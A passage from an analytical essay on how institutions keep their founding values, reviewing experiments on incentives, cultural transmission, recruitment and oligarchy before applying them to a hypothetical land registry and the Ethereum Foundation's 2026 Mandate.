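An institution meant to survive for generations has to worry most about lasting effects. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a model, by Hwang and Bowles, in which people partly copy whatever values seem common, and incentives make those values harder to see. Suppose six of the nine keepers would leave old entries alone out of conviction. With no penalty, a new clerk who watches them can tell that most of them care. With a heavy penalty, all nine behave well, and she may conclude that they are only afraid of being punished.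 If she copies what she takes to be the majority view, she won't come to share the conviction, even though six keepers still hold it.

Hour-long experiments can't test this properly, but some have found that an incentive's effects persist after it ends. In a public goods experiment by Falkinger and colleagues, Swiss students who had experienced an incentive scheme gave 26% less after it ended than students who had never had it.

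Other experiments find the reverse. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had participants play a cooperation game with a series of partners. In one group, each encounter had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing for another round, so cheaters could expect retaliation and cooperating was more profitable. In the other group, the chance was only one in eight, which made cheating more profitable. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, where selfishness had no consequences. Participants from the first group gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfishness. The effect appeared mainly among people who tended to rely on intuition, which fits the idea that they had formed a habit.

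No central authority enforced rules in that experiment. *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017) added one that fined people who contributed too little to a group project. Participants who had experienced effective enforcement later gave more money to a stranger, but they were no more willing to pay to punish somebody else's selfishness. For the registry, that would mean keepers who are kind to farmers but do not report a forger, a serious gap in an institution that relies on its members to enforce its rules.

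In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical cooperation games at the same time, with enforcement in only one. Cooperation also rose in the game without enforcement, by up to 30 to 40% of the increase in the game with it. Participants also became more generous and expected more of other people, including strangers. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that enforcement weakens values.

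The disagreement may arise because people learn from what a rule makes others do. When enforcement is good enough to make cooperation widespread, people come to expect it and get used to it. Bohnet and Frey, working with Steffen Huck, found a related pattern in an experiment on contracts. Strong enforcement made people keep their contracts. Weak enforcement also encouraged trustworthiness, because people were careful whom they dealt with and trustworthy people did better. Results were worst when the chance of enforcement was high enough for people to stop being careful but too low to make cheating unprofitable. A registry that occasionally audits its keepers and seldom acts on the findings may be worse off than one that openly relies on their honour.

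### Do market incentives suppress norms on blockchains?

Other Internet's essay makes a version of the crowding-out claim about blockchain communities. It argues that when a norm conflicts with what the code permits and the market rewards, people follow the code and then adopt new norms to match, which it calls "regression to the code". Besides the artists' lost resale fees and the ENS vote, its main example is Curve, a trading service on Ethereum. People who lock up Curve's tokens vote on which pools of money receive its rewards. A second service, Convex, created a market where anyone who wanted rewards for a pool could pay for those votes. Users openly call the payments bribes, and according to the essay nobody has tried to stop them.

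The essay supports this argument with chosen cases, not measurements. It has no record of what Curve's users thought about vote-buying before Convex existed, so it can't show that the market changed their minds. Perhaps the people who joined already had no objection to vote-buying. The artists' fees fit the theory better, because many users had accepted the norm before marketplaces began to compete by dropping it. But traders may still have believed that artists deserved the fee and refused to pay it when others weren't paying. The essay also describes exceptions, such as Protocol Guild, through which projects voluntarily share the cost of maintaining Ethereum's core software.

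### Which rules backfire, and on whom

Penalties seem safest when the people bound by them helped choose them. In an experiment with 102 Swiss students, Tyran and Feld found that a mild penalty had no significant effect when the experimenters imposed it, but greatly improved compliance when the group had voted for it. Part of the difference may be that groups willing to vote for a penalty were already more cooperative, or that members could infer from the vote what the others intended. A related political objection to Bowles, published in Boston Review, is that a lawmaker who skilfully manages people's motives without letting them deliberate is more like Plato's philosopher king than Aristotle's legislator, whom Bowles takes as his model. This is a problem for a long-lived institution because only the first keepers vote on the founders' penalties. Later keepers could vote to reaffirm them,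 but a real vote would also let them reject the penalties.

The message a penalty sends also affects behavior, even without a fine. Masclet and colleagues let members of a group give one another disapproval points, which had no effect on anyone's earnings. Contributions rose to about the same level as when members could impose fines. But when Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game in 16 places around the world, members of some groups punished those who had contributed most. This was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak, so peer enforcement is least reliable in the societies where a founder would most want a substitute for shared values.

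The laboratory results carry over to some people in responsible jobs. Bohnet and Baytelman tested 353 senior executives in the United States and found that the option to punish made the more generous ones return less money. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that after the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit in December 2001, ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and sick days for the following year rose from 6,432 to 13,431. This looks like anger at a boss who had broken an understanding, but without a comparison group, one can't rule out other causes.

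There are also good reasons for caution. Mellström and Johannesson found in Sweden that an offer of payment cut the share of women willing to become blood donors from 52% to 30%, with no effect on men. But *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed 19 incentives that blood services had actually used and found that 18 had increased donations. Laboratory games also tend to measure how much people give, while the registry mainly needs its keepers to refrain from acts such as forging an entry. An official who feels insulted may do less work without going that far.

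The findings would suggest treating blockchain validators differently from volunteers who review code. A validator who stakes a deposit to earn a return has little civic motive to lose, so threatening to take the deposit should do little harm. A volunteer who reviews Ethereum's or Bitcoin's code out of conviction has much more of that motive to lose, and her most valuable work, such as noticing a flaw that nobody asked her to look for, is also the hardest to require by rule.

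## Do values survive a change of personnel?

A volunteer who reviews code out of conviction will eventually stop, and somebody else will take over. If commitments last only while maintainers value them, her successor has to value them too, either because she learns to on the job or because she already did when she applied. Neither helps much if a few insiders have gained control over who may join. Hope and Ludlow trust education to pass values on but offer no data. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied how newcomers learn values, who applies, and how insiders gain control.

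### What newcomers pick up

In *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture* (1961), the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell replaced the members of a group one at a time, much as an institution does. They sat people in a dark room with a single point of light, which stays still but appears to drift a few inches. The first groups consisted mainly of the experimenters' confederates, who said the light had moved about 15 inches, and the genuine participants went along with them. After each round of estimates, a newcomer replaced one member, until all the confederates had gone.

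Traces of the exaggeration lasted for about four or five more replacements, or "generations", according to *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008). After that, people gave much the same estimates as groups that had never met a confederate.

Even faithful copying may fail in the end. Suppose the founders' estimate is 12 inches too high, and each newcomer gives 80% weight to what her predecessor says and 20% to what she sees. The first newcomer's estimate is 9.6 inches too high, the second's is 7.7 and the tenth's is 1.3. If each newcomer gives 98% weight to her predecessor, the error shrinks much more slowly, but by the hundredth newcomer it is still down to 1.6 inches. A value can disappear in the same way, without anyone opposing it, if each generation gives it slightly less weight than the last.

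In this calculation, each newcomer learns only from the person before her. A new keeper at the registry can also read what the founders wrote, which lets her notice if her colleagues have drifted. This works only if she understands the writing as the founders did.

The sociologist Lynne Zucker used the same illusion in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), but varied what participants believed. Some thought they were making estimates alongside another person. Others heard that they belonged to an organisation whose members came and went. In a third version, the longest-serving member also had a title, Light Operator. Participants passed on the exaggerated estimates much more faithfully in the organisation, and most faithfully when there was a Light Operator. They were also slower to change their estimates when someone new gave lower ones.

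Zucker's participants had no reason to value a long estimate, but they seem to have accepted it as the way the job was done. A role can therefore pass a norm on to newcomers even when nobody believes in it, which is encouraging for a registry with indifferent keepers. But the estimates were wrong, and the title made them harder to correct. People would defer in the same way to a head keeper who says that fixing a misspelt name doesn't count as altering an entry.

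A norm is more likely to survive turnover if newcomers find that following it benefits them. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four students choose between red and blue anagrams, and replaced one student every 12 minutes. Each solved red anagram earned everyone 10 cents, while a blue one earned everyone 25 cents but forced the group to wait before trying another. An anagram took about a minute, so with a three-minute wait, each person could earn roughly 75 cents per 12-minute generation from blue and 120 from red. All six groups with this wait strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, even though blue looked better at first sight. When the wait was only one minute, blue paid slightly better, and the groups' preferences were weak and unstable.

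In that experiment, newcomers' own earnings confirmed what the others told them. A new keeper is told that open records matter, but they mainly bring her requests and complaints, while farmers and buyers get the benefits. Her experience pulls her away from what her elders taught, just as what participants saw in the dark room pulled them away from what they had been told. The founders could change this by paying her for each request she answers, but then she might learn to value the payment instead of the openness.

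Explanation seems to matter as well. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a game, devised by Schotter and Sopher, in which two players earned money only if they chose the same option, though each preferred a different one. Some pairs could see everything that earlier pairs had chosen and earned, while others received advice from their predecessors. Conventions lasted for long periods when players received advice, but behaviour fluctuated constantly when they had only the record. A new keeper may therefore benefit less from an archive of old decisions than from an hour with her predecessor. This result gives some support to Hope and Ludlow's remedy.

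But advice tends to get shorter as people repeat it. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants about an imaginary island where purple berries are poisonous to creatures called Glerks. Each participant wrote down what a Glerk parent should teach a child, and the next generation of participants learned from those notes. Some chains of participants started with other dangers, such as caves with tigers. Over four generations, more and more people wrote only "don't eat the purple berries" and left out the poison. People also became more likely to treat the warning as a rule. On a scale from 1 to 6, average agreement that the act was forbidden rose from 3.48 among people who had read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

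So a fourth-generation keeper might be stricter about old entries than the founders were, and know less about why they matter. She would refuse to forge a title. But if the registry buys a database that saves only the latest version of each record, nobody has "altered an entry", and she may see nothing wrong with it if she never heard that the old versions serve as evidence in court.

Few people care how far a light moves or what Glerks eat, but the replacement method has also been used on racial attitudes. *Personality and Attitude Change Through Normative Pressure* (Colman, 1968), a thesis written at the University of Cape Town under apartheid, had 226 participants answer questions about Africans, either alone in writing or aloud in a group. The other group members, at first all confederates, expressed uniformly favourable or uniformly hostile views. Colman found extreme changes of attitude,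 and the groups passed on both kinds of norm as newcomers replaced the confederates. Speaking in front of others may have changed what people said more than what they thought, but newcomers still learn from what the others say.

### From minutes to generations

A laboratory generation lasts minutes, but the founders of a registry have to plan for decades. The longest test comes from the Habsburg Empire, which ruled much of central and eastern Europe until 1918 and had a reputation for fairly honest officials. Its old border runs through present-day Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. Within each country, people on both sides have lived under the same national institutions for generations. Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, in *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, compared people living near the border on opposite sides. Those on the formerly Habsburg side trusted the courts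 and police more and were less likely to bribe them.

In *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions*, Becker and Woessmann (2013) tried to rule out other causes. They used a 2006 survey to compare communities within 200 kilometres of each other. The difference vanished when they placed a hypothetical border 100 kilometres further in or out, so it did not simply reflect greater trust among people further west. Medieval trade routes and city sizes did not differ across the real border. People's trust in one another, in parliament and in the president did not differ either, and the effect was confined to the local offices where citizens deal with officials face to face.

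Conduct can evidently outlast both the people and the institution that started it, in this case by almost 90 years. It is less clear how it lasted. Wars and expulsions moved so many people that Becker and Woessmann doubt families alone could have passed it on. They suggest that schools, the quality of officials and people's repeated dealings with one another may also have played a part. If repeated dealings were the main cause, the Habsburg legacy may be closer to Basu's shared expectations than to conviction. In that case, clerks don't ask for bribes and farmers don't offer them because neither group hears of the other doing so.

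The comparison is weaker in the south. *History matters*, a study of Croatia, notes that the Habsburg side of the Ottoman border was mostly a military frontier. The army governed the people there, so the civil service may deserve less of the credit.

In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore the fines. Between November 1997 and November 2002, the diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 each, while those from Norway, Sweden and Canada had none. Diplomats from countries that surveys rated as more corrupt generally had more unpaid tickets, which suggests that they brought their norms with them.

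Late in 2002, the city gained the power to take away the special number plates of diplomats who didn't pay, and violations fell by about 98%. When breaking the rule cost nothing, the norms of a diplomat's home country did much to predict who would break it. Once it had a price, they mattered far less. (An embassy can also order its staff to pay, so a clean record may say more about the ambassador than about the drivers.)

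### Who wants the job

An institution that attracts people who already share its values has less to teach them. But selection, meaning which kinds of people join, stay or leave, can also work against the institution.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang tested whether students who cheat are more likely to want government jobs. They asked 669 final-year students at colleges in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid more for higher numbers. The totals can't prove whether any one student was honest, but honest totals average 147, and only about one honest student in a hundred would report more than 173. About a third of the students reported more than that. Students with totals above the median were about 6% more likely to want a government job.

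Hanna and Wang gave the same dice task to 165 government nurses and found that those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. The task therefore seems to predict dishonesty in office. Selecting the applicants with the highest ability would not have made the workforce more honest, because they were no more honest than the rest.

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries. More than 800 students at the University of Copenhagen played a similar dice game for money. The honest students wanted public jobs, while the dishonest ones cared more about pay and preferred the private sector, where they could earn more. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

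This complicates Myerson's advice to pay officials well enough that they fear dismissal, because the same pay may attract people who need more watching. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the checks are and what else the job offers. An Indian government post may attract people because it offers chances to take bribes. If so, better auditing would draw more honest applicants as well as improve the conduct of existing staff.

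Even moderate selection can change an institution a great deal. Suppose half the people in the registry's district are honest, and the registry fills its nine posts at random from those who apply. If honest people are twice as likely as others to apply, two-thirds of the applicants are honest, and the chance that at least five of the nine keepers are honest is about 86%. If honest people in the same district are half as likely as others to apply, the chance falls to about 14%.

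A registry's reputation for honesty or corruption tends to reinforce itself. Honest applicants may not want to work among bribe-takers, and crooks have less reason to join an office where nobody pays bribes. These choices may then keep the registry as it is, whether or not its founders would have approved.

Both studies rely mainly on the jobs students said they wanted, and employers may choose differently among those who apply. Honesty is also narrower than commitment. A scrupulously honest keeper may think open records help burglars and vote to close them.

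### How a few people take over

Newcomers may share the founders' values and still have no say. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that this happens in every large organisation, including those that exist to promote democracy. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which wanted equality for workers. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot decide everything at meetings, so it hires full-time officials. The officials learn how to run the party, control its newspapers and money, and become hard to replace. Most members are busy, and many are grateful to the officials. In time, the leaders come to care more about protecting the organisation and their own positions than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

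The iron law of oligarchy may have exceptions. Lipset, Trow and Coleman described one in *Union Democracy* (1956). The American printers' union had two lasting internal parties, and members repeatedly voted one out and the other in. The losers kept their skills and contacts, so the union always had people who could take over from its leaders.

Wikis, websites that their readers can edit, seemed to offer another way out, because they need few paid officials and anyone can contribute. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill examined the complete editing histories of 683 wikis. As the wikis gained contributors, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, who are users with extra powers such as blocking others. The existing administrators did more of the editing on policy pages and undid more of the work of experienced contributors who were not administrators.

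Entrenched administrators may be defending the wiki's purpose against newcomers who don't understand it. But entrenchment also makes that purpose depend on who belongs to the group, which ended badly at Croatian Wikipedia.

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia, introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. Articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist government during the Second World War. In 2013, the country's education minister advised students not to use the site.

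Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill compared it with its sister editions in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024). Croatian and Serbian are close enough that speakers understand each other. The two editions were of similar age and size, used the same software and had the same basic policy that articles must be neutral. Nationalists put pressure on both, but Serbian Wikipedia largely escaped capture. From interviews with people who had worked on these sites, the researchers identified three conditions that came together in the Croatian case:

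1. People saw the site as a prize worth capturing.
2. In its early years, few people could gain positions of authority on it.
3. Its members preferred to settle matters through personal relationships instead of formal procedures.

The third condition complicates the shared-values view. Founders who are friends and trust one another may see little need for rules about who becomes an administrator or how to remove one. That works well until the people change, and by then rules are harder to agree on than they would have been in the early years, when they seemed unnecessary.

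Croatian Wikipedia also had much of what the advocates of software and exit recommend. It kept a public history of every edit, and anyone could legally copy its articles and start again elsewhere. Some editors left for other language editions, so the site, like Hirschman's railways, lost the people most likely to resist. Readers kept coming, since a copy under another name would not have appeared at the top of their search results. The group lost control only after volunteers from the wider Wikipedia community stepped in and banned a leading administrator in November 2020. The community had known about the problem for at least seven years by then.

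Four encyclopaedias are probably too few to establish a general law, and interviews conducted after a takeover may make its causes look clearer than they were. But the software and written values were roughly the same across all four, which is true of few other comparisons.

### The Ethereum Foundation writes its values down

The Ethereum Foundation is trying to guard against this kind of decay while its founders are still around. It employs researchers and coordinates upgrades to Ethereum, but it can't force operators to adopt them. On 13 March 2026, it published a statement of principles called the Mandate and stored a signed copy on Ethereum's ledger. The board's announcement, *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026), argues that as a system matures, people must write down what they used to carry as habits and instincts.

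The Mandate ranks four properties above everything else: censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security. The Ethereum Foundation treats them as indivisible, so nobody may sacrifice one to win more users. It would count a billion users on a centralised service as a failure. These priorities closely resemble the level-two values that Hope and Ludlow want maintainers to share.

The authors wrote for "a thousand-year horizon" and expect principles to erode, because standards are "far easier to lose than to regain". They say they are starting as high as they can to slow the decline. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a high start helps less than reducing the loss at each handover. If each handover loses a fifth of the standard, doubling the starting level delays the decline by only about three handovers. Cutting the loss from 20% to 2% makes the standard last about eleven times as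 long. So the Foundation's recruitment and training should matter far more than how high the first version sets the standard.

The Mandate says the Foundation hires people who are "deeply aligned with the mission" and asks its allies to agree with it on principles but not on style. It also tells staff to make the Foundation less necessary. They should take on only critical tasks that nobody else will reliably do, and hand each one over once an aligned group can manage it, until Ethereum passes the walkaway test. The Mandate acknowledges that several earlier attempts to establish other stewards for Ethereum died out.

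The Mandate gives nobody outside the Foundation the power to enforce it. It says the Foundation should "fall on its own sword" if it breaks its promise to Ethereum, but doesn't say who would decide whether it had.

### What happened next

Accounts differ on whether staff had to sign the document. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, stated as fact in May that the Foundation had asked employees to sign a "cypherpunk manifesto" and reversed course a few days later after an outcry. (Cypherpunks favour using cryptography to protect individual freedom.) The Defiant's *EF Exodus Fuels Calls for New Price-Focused Ethereum Organization* mentions only rumours that staff had to sign or resign, and says the Foundation declined to comment on them at the time.

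Many senior people left in the same months. The Defiant counted at least eight departures by late May, five of them that month, and Unchained counted nine. Two of the three leaders of the group that works on Ethereum's core rules left, and the third, Alex Stokes, was on a planned sabbatical. Josh Stark, who developed the theory of hardness, also left, as did Trent Van Epps, the founder of Protocol Guild, and Julian Ma, a co-author of the FOCIL proposal against censorship.

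The timing only partly supports the idea that the Mandate caused the departures. Tomasz Stańczak, one of the two executive directors, announced his resignation on 13 February, a month before the Mandate was published. Neither outlet reports that anyone gave the Mandate as a reason for leaving. Unchained quotes an observer who wondered whether people were tired, had stopped believing in Ethereum or could earn more elsewhere. Ryan Berckmans, an investor, saw the departures as a healthy handover to younger developers.

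The job cuts in June are more clearly connected to the Mandate. The Ethereum Foundation's *Organizational* (2026) updates say that 54 people, roughly 20% of the staff, were leaving at the end of a reorganisation that was part of implementing both the Mandate and a separate policy on the Foundation's money. The announcement doesn't separate the two causes. A person could also lose a job under the Mandate, whatever their values, because the Foundation had decided to hand over their work.

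On 29 July, the Foundation announced that pcaversaccio, a pseudonymous security specialist, had joined its board, alongside Aya Miyaguchi, Vitalik Buterin and the Swiss lawyer Patrick Storchenegger. The new member had written *The Ethereum Cypherpunk Manifesto* in 2024 and had helped to shape the Mandate with advice, for which the board thanked pcaversaccio in March. As a board member, pcaversaccio now also has a say in how the Mandate is interpreted.

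### Does screening preserve values or narrow them?

The case for choosing people by their values is strong. Selznick thought that a young organisation needs a core of believers, and the Danish study suggests that public service stays honest partly because of who wants to join. The Foundation also faces pressure to change its aims. Dankrad Feist, a former researcher there, has called for a new organisation with at least a billion dollars and a board of people who want the price of ether to rise. Supporters of the present arrangement reply that the Foundation could spend years replacing miners with validators because it kept its distance from the market, and that an organisation chasing returns might have dropped the work.

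Whatever happened in March, a signature would be a poor way to choose who stays. Suppose an organisation has 100 employees, of whom 70 are committed to its values, 20 are indifferent and 10 are opposed. It tells them to sign a pledge or leave. All the indifferent employees sign, and so do eight of the opponents, who want to keep their salaries. Ten of the committed employees refuse because they dislike loyalty pledges. Committed employees are now 60 of the remaining 88, or 68%, down from 70%. People who hold their principles firmly, including a principle against coercion, may be the most likely to leave.

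The Mandate contains a better test in its guidance on which outside teams the Foundation should support. Staff are supposed to look past fashionable language and endorsements and examine the choices a team has repeatedly made. The document contrasts a polished team that talks about freedom but keeps part of its design secret with an obscure one that publishes everything and invites criticism. By that standard, Ma's years of work on censorship resistance count for more than a signature on any document would.

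Some disagreements that look like conflicts of values are also disagreements about means. Ryan Sean Adams, who co-founded the media company Bankless, wants an organisation devoted to raising ether's price. The journalist Laura Shin argues that attention to price would help spread the Foundation's principles to more people. A screen that treats Adams and Shin alike would exclude someone who values the four properties but has a different theory of how to protect them, and the Foundation would need that person if its own theory turned out to be wrong.

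Choosing similar people has another drawback. Under the registry's six-signature rule, nine independent keepers, each with a 0.2 probability of signing a corrupt alteration, left a risk of about 0.3%. Suppose careful screening halves that probability to 0.1 but makes the keepers so alike in background and outlook that there is a one-in-twenty chance of something raising it to 0.8 for all of them at once. The chance of six signatures rises to about 4.6%, some fifteen times as high, even though each keeper is usually more trustworthy than before. Screening would reduce the risk only if the chance of a common shift were below about one in three hundred, and nobody knows what that chance is in a real institution.

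Screening can preserve bad values as well as good ones. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia also kept out people who disagreed with them, and this worked for years. A group that chooses its own successors preserves whatever it currently believes, even if those beliefs have changed since the founding. Outsiders with some say in appointments could notice the change, but they may never have shared the founders' values, which is what the Foundation's founders fear.

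Making the Foundation less important would limit the damage if its values did narrow. Ethereum's validators already join differently. *Machine politics* (Rennie, 2022) explains that anyone who deposits 32 ether can become one without approval. The network deducts small amounts from validators who are slow or offline. It deducts larger amounts from those who vote for two competing blocks, and forces them out. If more than a third are absent, it reduces the absentees' deposits until the rest again hold two-thirds of the total. These penalties depend on what validators do, so a validator may despise privacy and open source and still pass every check.

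These checks cover only the duties written into the software. Under the Mandate, the Foundation keeps critical tasks such as core upgrades and long-term research until others can take them on. So although the network admits anyone who behaves correctly, for now it depends heavily on people the Foundation chose for their beliefs.
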